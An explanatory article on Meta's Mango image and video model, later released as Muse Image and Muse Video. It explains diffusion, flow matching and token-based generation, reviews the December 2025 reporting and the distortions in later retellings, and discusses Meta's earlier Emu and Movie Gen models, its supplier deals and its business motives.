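# Mango: Meta's image and video generation model, from the December 2025 report to Muse Image and Muse Video

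## What was Mango, and how do image and video generators work?

Mango was Meta's internal name for an artificial intelligence (AI) model that generates images and videos. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the AI division Meta founded in June 2025, described it to staff in December 2025 along with Avocado, a language model. The Wall Street Journal reported his remarks, and The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*, which briefly summarizes that report, says the release was planned for the first half of 2026. On 7 July 2026, Meta released an image model, Muse Image, and previewed a video model, Muse Video. According to Quartz, CNBC identified Muse Image as the former Mango, but Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), does not mention the old name. Muse Image and Muse Video share a pretraining base, meaning they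 have the same first stage of training, which fits the December account of one project for images and video. Meta now also offers Muse Image to outside developers.

Image generators turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most are either diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, or token-based models, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. Meta did not disclose in the launch post which type Muse Image is. It did publish the full design of an earlier generator in *Movie Gen* (2024), which makes that model a useful example, though nothing in the launch post shows that Muse Image inherited its design.

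### From noise to a picture

A picture of 768 by 768 pixels holds about 1.77 million numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Most of this is detail too fine for the eye to notice, but early diffusion models processed all of it. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest of these models would take a single graphics processor 150 to 1,000 days, and that producing 50,000 sample pictures would take about five days.

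To fix this, they split the job in two. First, engineers train an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Then they train the generator to produce latents and leave the fine texture to the decoder. In Movie Gen, the encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. The 768-pixel picture becomes a grid of 96 by 96 by 16, or about 147,000 numbers, a twelfth as many as in the original.

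The generator learns from pictures with captions. The *Movie Gen* team used on the order of a billion captioned images and 100 million captioned video clips. Since a network can learn only those links between words and pictures that the captions express, the team had a language model write the clips' captions, at an average of 100 words each. A single training exercise in a diffusion model of the kind Rombach and colleagues built runs as follows. The computer takes the latent of a real picture, mixes in random noise at a strength it picks at random, and feeds the result to the network along with the noise level and the caption. The network estimates which noise went in. Training then adjusts the network so as to shrink the average squared error:

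loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

In this formula, ε is the noise that the computer added, z_t is the noisy latent, t is the noise level, c is the caption in numerical form, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. After enough training at every noise level, the network can remove a little noise from any grid, even one that is pure noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Removing it all at once would produce a blur, because the best single guess from pure noise is an average of all the pictures that would suit the caption. Each small step narrows the range of possible pictures, which makes the next estimate sharper.

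The prompt "a cat and a bird on a windowsill" has eight words, and the Movie Gen team observed that most users type fewer than ten. Their model had trained on long, dense captions, so they first had a language model expand short prompts into fuller descriptions. Text encoders, which are networks already trained on written language, then convert the description into a list of vectors (rows of numbers that represent the meaning of the words). Movie Gen uses three of these encoders, one of which works letter by letter and handles any wording that should appear in the picture.

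Next the computer fills a 96 by 96 by 16 grid with random numbers. A different random filling would lead to a different cat.

The prompt now has to steer the removal of noise, and it does so through cross-attention, the mechanism that Rombach and colleagues added to diffusion models for this purpose. Every position in the grid produces a query vector and every word produces a key vector and a value vector. The network multiplies queries with keys to get matching scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the words' values in those proportions:

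Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and softmax is the function that converts scores into weights. Suppose that one position scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for both "bird" and "windowsill". Softmax then gives "cat" about 79 percent of the weight and each of the others about 11 percent, so the next step pushes that patch towards fur. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on text-to-image generation, includes maps of these weights for a prompt with a cat and a bird, and each of the two words concentrates on the region where its animal appears. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey, uses the term "soft alignment" for this link between words and regions: each word has some influence everywhere and most of it in one place.

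Many systems also amplify the prompt's influence. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. Movie Gen sets the strength of this guidance at 7.5. After 50 steps the grid holds a clean latent, and the decoder turns it into 768 by 768 pixels in a single pass. Movie Gen found that, in video generation, the network changes its input most in the first steps, where the layout of the scene takes shape. It therefore uses 25 small steps followed by 25 increasingly large ones, which comes close to the quality of 250 equal steps.

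### Flow matching, and the token-based alternative

Movie Gen is strictly speaking a flow matching model. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, developed this method at Meta AI and the Weizmann Institute. It keeps the journey from noise to picture and changes what the network predicts: a velocity, meaning the direction and speed in which every number in the grid should move. Call the pure noise x₀ and the real picture's latent x₁. In the most common version, training places the noisy example on the straight line between them,

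x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

with t running from 0 to 1, and the correct velocity is simply x₁ − x₀. (Movie Gen adds a correction of one part in 100,000, which makes no difference to the idea.) If one number in the grid starts at −0.8 and should end at 0.4, then halfway along it stands at −0.2, and its velocity is 1.2 all the way. Fifty equal steps would each add 0.024.

During generation, the end point is unknown. The same noisy grid could lead to many pictures, and the network learns the average of the velocities toward them. The actual route therefore bends, and the program needs a new velocity estimate at every step. Lipman and colleagues warn that their straight path is optimal for a single training picture, but that this does not make the combined flow over all pictures optimal. The routes are still simpler than in older diffusion models, whose curved paths can overshoot the target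 and have to double back. *One-Step Flow Matching for Generative Modeling of Path-Dependent Physical Fields* (2026) reports that flow matching usually needs tens of steps, substantially fewer than diffusion.

Neither flow matching nor diffusion has to run the whole generation process during training. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as an advantage of flow matching over diffusion, but the diffusion training used by Rombach and colleagues also picks one noise level at random and checks one estimate. Flow matching's advantages are its path from noise to data and its more robust training. The Movie Gen team compared the two objectives directly and got better videos from flow matching, which was also less sensitive to how they scheduled the noise.

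People ordinarily use "diffusion model" for any model that turns noise into a picture over many small steps, including flow matching models. In the mathematics of Lipman and colleagues, however, diffusion is a special case of flow matching, with a particular curved path.

Token-based generators do without the noise. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, describes how they turn a picture into something like text. An encoder shrinks the picture to a grid of vectors, as before, and then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list that the system has learned. The picture is now a grid of entry numbers, or tokens. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learns to predict each token from all the earlier ones, so that the probability of a whole picture is a product of individual predictions:

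p(c) = p(c₁) · p(c₂ | c₁) · p(c₃ | c₁, c₂) · …

For the cat and the bird, the model would read the prompt, choose a token for the top left corner, and continue row by row to the bottom right. Shirvani credits the approach with stable training and with flexibility in what can steer it. It also lets one network write words and pictures in a single stream, which is attractive to a company that also builds language models. The drawback is that generation is slow, because a grid of 48 by 48 tokens takes 2,304 predictions, one after another. Movie Gen instead makes 50 passes over the entire grid, though each pass takes far more work than a single token. Rombach and colleagues also objected that reading a picture in a fixed order discards its two-dimensional structure, and that the method needs severe compression, which loses detail. They were judging the models of 2021, and designers have since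 built hybrids that combine the two approaches.

Meta's launch post mentions "visual tokens for generation" in Muse Image. The phrase doesn't show which family the model belongs to, because the Movie Gen paper also uses "token" for patches of a noisy grid.

### What video adds

A video generator can treat an image as a video with one frame, as Movie Gen does. But a program can't make a coherent video by generating each frame separately, because a cat, for example, would look different in every frame. All the frames have to be generated together, which takes more computation.

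Movie Gen groups its latent grid into patches of two by two positions, so a 768-pixel image becomes 2,304 tokens. Its longest video has 256 frames, or 16 seconds at 16 frames a second. The encoder also compresses time by a factor of eight, which leaves 32 latent frames and about 73,000 tokens, 32 times as many as for the image. The network compares every token with every other one, across space and time, which is how the cat in the last frame matches the cat in the first. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, from about 5 million for the image to about 5.4 billion for the video, a factor of roughly 1,000. Computation in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so total computation rises by a factor between 32 and 1,000.

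These computing demands shaped how Meta trained the model, which has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The team began with small still images, because a model that started on images and videos together learned more slowly and produced worse-looking results after the same amount of computing. They added video next and raised the resolution last. They used up to 6,144 Nvidia H100 processors at once. Even so, the main model's output is limited to 768 pixels, and a second, smaller model enlarges it to full high definition.

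Generated video can fail in ways that a still image cannot, and human evaluators checked Movie Gen's videos for three such failures. Frame consistency fails when objects morph, blur or vanish, often in fast scenes or when one object passes behind another. Motion completeness fails when too little moves. For example, a model trained on few clips of pandas playing the piano may respond to a prompt for one with a nearly frozen picture and a moving camera. Motion naturalness fails when limbs, faces or falling objects move in ways that break the rules of anatomy or physics. A model can do well on one measure at the expense of another, since wildly distorted movement still counts as plenty of motion. Cutting the number of generation steps also degrades a video's movement, and how well that movement follows the prompt, sooner than it degrades a still image.

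Meta's 2024 system generated sound with a separate model of 13 billion parameters, trained on about a million hours of audio, which adds matching effects and music to a finished video. For Muse Video, Meta advertises "native audio support" and lists the synchronisation of sound and picture among the model's remaining weaknesses.

### Training stages and Elo ratings

Meta's account of Muse Image repeatedly uses three terms from language model research. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's launch post for the language model that works with Muse Image, describes pretraining as the foundation for everything later. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training makes the highly rated kinds of attempt more likely.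 Test-time compute is the computation a model uses on one request after training, for instance to reason for longer before answering or to make several drafts and keep the best.

Whether any of this yields better pictures is a matter of taste, and software is a poor judge of it. The Movie Gen team concluded that automated measures of video quality were unreliable and relied on people, who saw two videos side by side and picked the better one. Arena, a public website, does the same on a large scale: visitors compare two anonymous outputs and vote. From the votes it computes an Elo rating for each model, a type of score that began in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer the higher-rated model:

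expected preference = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the rating gap. With d = 100, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and 1/1.56 comes to 0.64. A lead of 100 points thus means that people should prefer the leading model in about 64 percent of comparisons and the other one in the remaining 36. Equal ratings give 50 percent. A lead of 20 points gives only 53 percent, so neighbours on a leaderboard can be nearly impossible to tell apart in a single vote, while a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

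The Elo formula uses only the gap between two models' ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. A rating has no meaning outside the pool of models and voters that produced it. In its launch post, Meta reports Elo scores from Arena, as of 5 July 2026, and from in-house comparisons between different settings of Muse Image. These are separate pools, so an in-house score doesn't show where the model would rank on Arena.

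## What exactly was reported in December 2025?

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on Thursday 18 December 2025. Meghan Bobrowsky's article, *Meta is developing a new image and video-focused AI model codenamed Mango*, described an internal question-and-answer session that Meta had held the same day. Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, appeared with Chris Cox, its chief product officer, and told employees about two models in development. This account relies on other outlets' summaries of the article, not on the Journal's own text. The fullest summary is *Meta Reported to Develop New AI Image and Video Model Mango* (Sun, 2025), on the business site TMTPost. The short article in The Decoder and Benzinga's *Meta To Reportedly Serve Up 'Mango' And 'Avocado' AI Models In 2026* (2025) match it on the main points.

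Wang described Mango as a model for images and video. The priority for Avocado, the text model, was better coding. Meta aimed to release both in the first half of 2026. Wang also said the company was in the early stages of exploring world models, which learn about their surroundings from visual information. None of the three accounts presents Mango itself as a world model, quotes Wang directly about Mango, or attributes any particular statement to Cox.

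The Journal got its information from people inside the company. Gülen (2025), in *Meta Platforms developing Mango AI for images and videos*, wrote that these sources had attended the session. Benzinga asked Meta for comment and got no immediate reply. Wang was in a position to know the plans, so the main doubts were whether the anonymous sources accurately repeated what he told his staff and whether Meta would keep to the plan.

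Other reporting supports the account, but more strongly for Avocado than for Mango. CNBC and Bloomberg had both written about Avocado the week before. CNBC expected it in the first quarter of 2026, while Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) gave "sometime next spring". Both dates fall within the Journal's target of the first half of the year. CNBC also reported that many people at Meta had expected Avocado before the end of 2025. A Meta spokesperson responded that training was "going according to plan". Benzinga's remark that Avocado had slipped into 2026 fits CNBC's reporting, but none of these outlets mentions an earlier date for Mango.

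Confirmation of Mango came slowly. In January 2026 Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told reporters in Davos that the new lab had delivered its first models internally. He did not confirm which ones, according to Storyboard18's *Meta’s new AI lab delivers first internal models* (2026), which drew on Reuters. In March The Decoder again listed Mango as an image and video generator that Meta was building, though it could have been repeating the Journal. The best evidence came in July, when CNBC identified Muse Image as the former Mango. As for the date, Deutscher's *Meta launches image generation model with coding, search capabilities* (2026) covered the launch on 7 July, a week after the first half of the year had ended.

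### What was missing from the report

The three summaries contain no technical details about Mango, such as whether it was a diffusion model or a token-based one, how many parameters it had, or what pictures and videos Meta was training it on. They also leave out test results, sample images, the price, which Meta apps would use the model, and whether outside developers would be able to download it, as they could with Meta's Llama language models.

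Bloomberg and CNBC discussed openness only for Avocado. Bloomberg's sources thought Meta might launch it as a "closed" model, one that the company controls and can sell access to. Sun reported this alongside the news about Mango and credited each claim to the outlet it came from. Other sites were less careful. Particle's *Meta Targets Early 2026 for 'Mango' and 'Avocado' AI Models* placed "a possible pivot toward paid access" above a summary of both models. The idea of paid access comes from Bloomberg's reporting on Avocado, and Bloomberg, CNBC and Sun do not extend it to Mango.

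It is also unclear how much of Mango existed in December. Zuckerberg and Wang discussed that period in October 2026 on a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. According to the transcript in Cheeky Pint (2026), *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 the leadership was excited about the lab's progress, but "we haven't seen the models yet". He did not specify which models. If they included Mango, Wang was describing work in progress that Zuckerberg had not yet seen in finished form.

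### What later coverage added

Within days, sites rewriting the Journal's story had changed details of it. Ubergizmo (2025) turned the staff session into "an interview" in which Wang and Cox "confirmed" the release dates. An interview would have put Meta on the record, but the company had made no public commitment. Gülen gave the target correctly as the first half of 2026 in one paragraph but as "early 2026" in others, a narrower window that would have made a July release look much more overdue than it was.

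The detail about world models changed most in the retelling. The Business Standard's *Meta's next AI move targets the growing video generation market* said Wang was "developing" them, while Sun and Benzinga said he was in the early stages of exploring them. It added that such models could reason, plan and act without training on every possible scenario. That description may come from the Journal, since it is a common way of explaining the idea, but none of the three careful accounts includes it. The same article described Meta's 2025 restructuring as something the company still planned to do.

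The news aggregator Ground News went further in *Meta Is Developing New AI Image and Video Model Code-Named ‘Mango’*, saying that Wang's division, MSL, had "reported a breakthrough in world models". It also reported three new models instead of two, probably by counting the world-model research as a product. No account of the session supports either claim, and a brief summary of the Journal's article on the same page mentions only two models.

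Another error on that page shows how such mistakes arise when a person or program joins separate facts into a false sequence of events. Ground News wrote that Meta raised its spending forecast after the disclosure and that its shares closed at $664.45, and it credited the investment strategist Beth Kindig. Benzinga's article contains all these details, but it mentioned the higher forecast together with Meta's latest quarterly results, which came out before the session. The share price came from Benzinga's own data service, and Kindig's comment was about the returns on Meta's AI spending.

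Claims that later outlets credited to the Journal are harder to judge. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Readies New AI Models to Take On OpenAI and Google*, the Journal's sources said that Meta was positioning the projects internally as "a major inflection point", and Wang had called Avocado the company's most ambitious language model yet. Neither statement appears in the three careful accounts. They could be loose paraphrases of the original article, but they are not reliable enough to present as Wang's views or quote as his words.

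The Indian trade site Storyboard18 ran a very similar story, also credited to the Journal. It is weak support, because both articles make the same odd mistake of naming Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model, as a Google competitor to Mango. Google's image and video generators were Nano Banana and Veo. One article probably borrowed from the other, or both borrowed from a third.

The most detailed claims have the weakest basis. *Meta's 2026 AI Gambit*, published in early January 2026 by TokenRing, a company that sells AI software, described Mango as a world model with a "social-first" architecture. It said that clips would last 5 to 10 seconds and have perfect lip-syncing, and it predicted that Meta would build the model into its smart glasses. TokenRing attributed some of these claims to unidentified "early internal reports" and gave no source for the rest. Nothing in the accounts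 of the session matches the precise figures, which are best treated as speculation.

### Why Wang was briefing Meta's staff

Wang had been at Meta for about six months. He joined after the company released Llama 4, a family of language models, to a lukewarm reception in April 2025. Critics accused Meta of publishing misleading benchmark figures, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the company repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the family's largest model. Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on test sets, the questions that benchmarks use to measure a model. A Meta AI executive who has since left said this was "simply not true", a denial that Fortune (2026) later quoted. By the summer, Meta still had no "reasoning" model, one trained to work through a problem before answering, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek all did. Zuckerberg had devoted a section of his remarks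 on the January earnings call to Llama. In October he mentioned it once, according to Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), a copy of CNBC's report.

Zuckerberg began asking for advice soon after the April launch. He called Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), which draws on the podcast, the call lasted about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. He recommended a small team of exceptional people, followed by a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with the direction of Llama 4 and was prepared to rebuild the team. This is the two men's own account, given after the lab had released several models, so it may make the decision look tidier than it was.

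In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, and Wang moved to Meta as part of the deal. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced MSL in a memo to staff, which Fortune obtained and published in full. The new division combined Meta's existing model and product teams, its research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), and a new lab that would build the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of the division. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, joined him to lead AI products and applied research.

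The memo named eleven other recruits, seven of whom had built models at OpenAI. Two had worked on image generation there. One of them, Huiwen Chang, helped create the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o and had earlier invented two token-based image-generation methods at Google, MaskGIT and Muse. The name that Google's Muse shares with Meta's Muse Image is not evidence of a shared design. A third recruit, Jiahui Yu, had led OpenAI's perception team and co-led work on images and other media for Google's Gemini models. MSL therefore had people from its first day with the right experience for a project like Mango. Zuckerberg later said that Wang had stressed such work from the beginning.

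Meta paid heavily for these people, but the amounts are disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering his researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. Bosworth told Meta staff that Altman was "being dishonest", according to *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Shibu, 2025). Bloomberg later reported packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for top researchers, but these cover several years of pay, so they do not settle the dispute over signing bonuses. According to Sun's summary of the Journal, by the December session Zuckerberg had personally recruited more than 20 researchers from OpenAI and assembled more than 50 new AI specialists in all.

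The lab had also been through a turbulent autumn. Wang led a reorganisation in August, and Fortune reported that month (2025) that he by then oversaw thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers. Meta cut 600 jobs in October. Several of the new researchers left, and in November Yann LeCun, the company's long-serving chief AI scientist, announced that he was leaving too. The core of Wang's group, TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), worked in a separate space next to Zuckerberg's office. *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025) described an us-versus-them mood between the newcomers and Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants.

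Cox was one of the executives who disagreed with Wang. Sherwood News, summarizing The New York Times, wrote that Cox and Bosworth had wanted Wang's team to focus on training a model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang had resisted. The disagreement became public days before Cox and Wang appeared together in front of employees.

None of the accounts gives Meta's reason for holding the session, which may have been routine. But staff had good cause to ask what the new division was building. Zuckerberg's June memo had set the goal of reaching the frontier of AI "in the next year or so", and the first half of 2026 would end exactly a year after he sent it. Wang recalled on the podcast that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, took him aside many times at an executive gathering in Hawaii around the end of 2025 to warn him that failure would be "very,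 very bad in financial terms". Zuckerberg remembered weighing a commitment of $100 billion or $200 billion at about the same time, and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work.

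## Why did Meta want its own image and video model?

When Wang described Mango to his staff, Meta already had its own image and video generators and had recently signed deals to use two other companies' generators. In his reported remarks, Wang gave no business case for a new model. The evidence about Meta's motives comes from what its executives said about earlier models, from those deals, and from where the company has since put Muse Image.

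### Emu

*Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presented a latent diffusion model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 billion images. Training on that scale teaches a model to draw almost anything, but many of its pictures look ordinary. To improve them, the team gave the model a short second round of training, called "quality-tuning", on 2,000 exceptionally good pictures.

To find those pictures, software first reduced billions of images to a few hundred million by removing any that were offensive, had too much text on them or did not match their captions. More filters brought the total down to 200,000, including one based on the number of likes, which a social media company has in abundance. Annotators then cut the total to 20,000, and people with a good knowledge of photography chose the final 2,000 for their composition, lighting, colour and ability to tell a story.

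The tuning lasted at most 15,000 steps of 64 pictures each, so training used each picture up to 480 times. The team stopped there, although the model's error was still falling, because longer training would have narrowed the range of things it could draw. On a standard set of prompts, people found the tuned model's pictures more appealing than the untuned model's in 82.9 percent of comparisons. They also preferred them to pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, a leading publicly available model, in 68.4 percent. The tuned model's pictures matched the prompts better too, though many of those comparisons ended in ties.

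Muse Image is the first image model from MSL, as AdNews' *Meta launches Muse Image generation model* (2026) describes it. Quartz called it "the company's first image generation model built in-house", but Meta's Emu came almost three years earlier.

### Movie Gen

Movie Gen, from October 2024, took the same approach to video. Six of Emu's seven lead researchers were among its core contributors. Its main model had 30 billion parameters and could make clips of up to 16 seconds, or 10.7 seconds at cinema's usual 24 frames a second.

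As with Emu, the team trained the model broadly and then tuned it on a small set of hand-picked examples. Annotators looked for clips with good lighting, vivid colours, real movement and a steady camera. They trimmed each clip to its best part and corrected its caption. The team tuned several versions of the model on different selections and averaged their parameters, because the versions differed in how well they handled motion, consistency and camera control. In side-by-side tests the tuned model beat the untuned one by a net 35 percentage points, meaning the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. *Movie Gen* uses the same measure for its lead over four rivals:

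| Rival | Overall quality | Amount of motion | Match with the prompt | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen3 | +35.0 | −1.7 | +10.5 | +48.5 |
| LumaLabs | +60.6 | +23.6 | +12.2 | +61.8 |
| OpenAI Sora | +8.2 | +8.9 | +17.7 | +11.6 |
| Kling 1.5 | +3.9 | −10.0 | −2.0 | +37.1 |

Without ties, a 35-point lead means winning about two in three comparisons. The overall quality scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so Movie Gen was level with Kling 1.5, a Chinese model, and probably, but not certainly, better than Sora. Kling's videos had more movement, but the Movie Gen team found some of it unnaturally large and distorted.

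Meta ran these tests itself. Three people judged each pair on most questions, and six on realism and beauty, where tastes differ more. For three of the rivals, the team used 1,003 prompts without picking out the best results for either side. It had no access to Sora, so it used clips OpenAI had published, which were probably among Sora's best. To compensate, the team generated five of its own videos for each of those prompts and chose one by hand. The Sora comparison is therefore less reliable than the other three.

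The separate sound model could extend a soundtrack to several minutes, but it could not generate voices. On 527 generated videos, listeners preferred its sound effects to those of ElevenLabs, its closest rival in that test, by a net 31 points. On 51 real videos, the lead was 13 points with a margin of error of 21.5 points. That result is too uncertain to support the paper's claim that the model beat every competitor by a lot.

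Two variants of the video model had obvious uses on a social network: one edited existing videos on instruction, and the other made videos of a particular person from a photograph. Evaluators judged the face in the best frame at least somewhat similar to the photograph in about 66 percent of cases, compared with under 4 percent for ID-Animator, an earlier research system.

For still images, the team gave Movie Gen a different autoencoder and tuned the model on roughly 1,000 pictures by Meta's in-house artists. In Meta's own comparison, it had a higher Elo rating than OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Midjourney V6.1 and Black Forest Labs' Flux.1.

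The network's design closely follows Llama 3, Meta's large language model. In a smaller experiment, this architecture beat the diffusion transformer, the usual choice for video, by a net 18.6 points on quality. The best model size for a given computing budget was also close to what Meta's Llama 3 research predicted. This suggests that a company experienced in training large language models could apply much of that experience to images and video.

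### Why the earlier models did not lead the market

Emu's lead over Stable Diffusion XL soon mattered less. When Meta tested Movie Gen's still images 13 months later, it compared them with newer models.

Chris Cox, who later appeared with Wang at the Mango session, wrote on Threads that Meta was not ready to release Movie Gen as a product soon because "it's still expensive and generation time is too long", according to PetaPixel's *Meta Shows Off its ‘Industry-Leading’ AI Video Generator Called Movie Gen* (2024).

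Connor Hayes, then Meta's vice president of product for generative AI, told the press that the company also had no "concrete product plan" for Movie Gen, in remarks quoted by the newsletter The Backlog. The research paper said the models needed "multiple improvements" before deployment. They still made mistakes with complex shapes, object handling and physics, and the sound could drift out of time with fast movements such as tap dancing. Meta also planned to add safety systems to reject prompts and videos that broke its rules.

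Meta tested Movie Gen with Hollywood filmmakers, its engineers wrote on the conference site @Scale (2024). *Generative Video Takes Off*, a review of that year's video models, predicted that Movie Gen would come to Instagram in 2025. But in 2025 Meta turned to outside suppliers for image technology.

### Midjourney, Black Forest Labs and the wish for independence

On 22 August 2025 Wang announced that Meta would license the "aesthetic technology" of Midjourney, an American company whose image generator is known for its polished style. He called for an "all-of-the-above approach" combining talented staff, computing power and outside partners, according to Engadget's *Meta is licensing Midjourney's AI image and video tech*. Midjourney remained independent, and its researchers were to work with Meta's. The Decoder's *Meta licenses Midjourney's "aesthetic technology" to improve visual quality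 of future models* said it was unclear whether Meta would use Midjourney's image models directly. The licence covered Meta's future models as well as its products, so it may have contributed to Mango as well as filling the gap until Mango was ready.

The Black Forest Labs deal became public less than three weeks later. Meta committed $35 million for the first year and $105 million for the second, according to one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025). Both companies declined to comment. The Mainstream (2025), also citing an unnamed source, put the total value of the startup's contracts at about $300 million, including Meta's. If both reports are right, Meta's contract made up almost half of that total.

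In Meta's own test less than a year earlier, Movie Gen's still images had ranked above those of both suppliers. The suppliers' models had probably improved since then, and a model can score well in a research comparison but still be too slow or expensive for a mass-market app. Meta still needed suppliers despite its earlier research.

Meta probably didn't build Mango mainly to save money on these contracts. The full $140 million is about 1 percent of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI, and about a quarter of a percent of Meta's revenue in the first three months of 2026, which the advertising trade site PPC Land puts at $56.3 billion.

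A better explanation is that Meta wanted control over the technology. A supplier can raise its prices, run short of capacity, or sell the same technology to competitors. Black Forest Labs had worked with Elon Musk's xAI and with Snap, which competes directly with Instagram. An in-house model is also easier to combine with Meta's other models. Muse Image and Muse Spark, for example, share tools and plan together.

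In 2026 Meta lost part of the capacity it had contracted for Google's Gemini models because Google was short of computing power. According to Quartz, this set back some internal projects and led Meta to ask employees to limit their AI use. Muse Spark has since taken over more of the work. Meta had started on Mango before this shortage, so the shortage cannot explain the original decision, but it gave the company another reason to continue.

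Fortune (2026) reported in February that Black Forest Labs was still powering image features for Meta. When Muse Image came out in July, CNBC reported that Meta intended to bring both suppliers' work in-house, according to Quartz. The change may be gradual. Axios' *Meta's AI catch-up effort gets a new look* (2026) says the model would take over image generation in Meta AI, the company's assistant, but only in some features of WhatsApp and Instagram. If the Black Forest Labs contract began around September 2025, its more expensive second year started after Muse Image launched, so Meta could be paying for outside technology while replacing it.

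### Vibes and time spent in Meta's apps

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, in the Meta AI app and on its website. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) explains that people could create a video from scratch, use their own material, or remix a video from the feed by changing its visuals, music or style. They could post the result to Vibes, send it to friends, or share it in Stories and Reels on Instagram and Facebook. Instagram users who saw a Meta AI video could tap it to remix it in the Meta AI app, which gave Meta a way to bring people from the established Instagram app to the newer Meta AI app.

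Meta described this version of Vibes as an early preview and said it was working on more powerful models. By 2026 Vibes had its own app and website, where edited videos can be up to 10 seconds long, according to Meta's help page.

Most of Meta's income comes from advertising, so it can profit from a free tool that keeps people in its apps. Hayes said in 2024 that Movie Gen would be "good for overall engagement in the apps". Reuters' *Meta Signs Startup Midjourney As Image Generation Partner* likewise suggested that the Midjourney deal could increase engagement.

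Meta's choice of where to offer Muse Image fits this motive. At launch, the model powered more than 30 new effects in Instagram Stories, and people in some countries could use it in their WhatsApp chats with Meta AI. Meta planned to add it to Facebook and Messenger. Users could share a picture directly to a chat, story or feed. Meta also let users put other people's public Instagram photos into their pictures, but withdrew this feature after three days.

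This is good evidence of Meta's goals, but not of whether it has met them. The Vibes announcement came too early to include usage figures. Even high usage would not prove that people spend more time in Meta's apps overall, because an hour spent on Vibes might replace an hour on Reels.

### Advertising

Meta can profit more directly by using the model in advertising. Its Advantage+ creative tools automate some of the steps in making an ad, and Muse Image would let brands change elements, swap styles and produce variations that suit their brand in fewer attempts, according to ICT Business' *Meta Unveils Muse Image AI Model*. This would be most useful to small businesses that cannot afford a designer or a photo shoot for each campaign.

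More than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making advertisements by the end of March 2026, up from 4 million about four months earlier, PPC Land reported. Small and medium-sized businesses accounted for most of the growth. These figures cover all of Meta's AI creative tools and predate the release of Muse Image, so they show that there is a market for generated advertising but not how the new model has performed in it. Meta's revenue for the quarter doesn't reflect the model's performance either, because it also predates the release.

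Even a small improvement would be valuable, though. Raising Meta's revenue by 0.1% would bring in about $56 million a quarter, more than Black Forest Labs was due to receive in its first year. That is only a hypothetical example, but it shows why a company of Meta's size might pay to develop its own image model even if it never sold any images.

Advertisers had to wait longer than the public for Muse Image. Quartz first reported that they had access at launch, but later in the same article wrote that access would come "in the coming weeks", which matches Meta's announcement. PPC Land confirmed that advertisers were still waiting after the launch and noted that Meta had not said whether they would have to turn the tool on themselves.

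A recent mistake with another Meta tool shows a risk in automatic advertising tools. In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI discovered that Meta had enrolled its account in an AI image-editing feature without its knowledge. The feature had deformed a bicycle in a supplier's photograph, and the ad ran on Instagram for about a week before REI noticed. Muse Image was not involved. A distorted picture that would amuse someone in a private chat can embarrass a company that is paying to show it to customers.

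### Subscriptions and sales to developers

Meta also charges some people for using Muse Image. Meta (2026) describes the model as free for "everyday creation" and offers more usage through subscription plans that it introduced in May 2026. According to PPC Land, the launch announcement did not say how many pictures a person could make before needing to subscribe. Charging heavy users helps cover the cost of computing while keeping the tool free for most people. The plans are not limited to Muse Image, so their total income would not be a measure of what the model earns.

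Outside developers can pay for the model separately. On 9 July 2026, Meta opened a public preview of its Model API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The preview began with Muse Spark 1.1, a language model, and by September Meta had added Muse Image at $0.01 per image.

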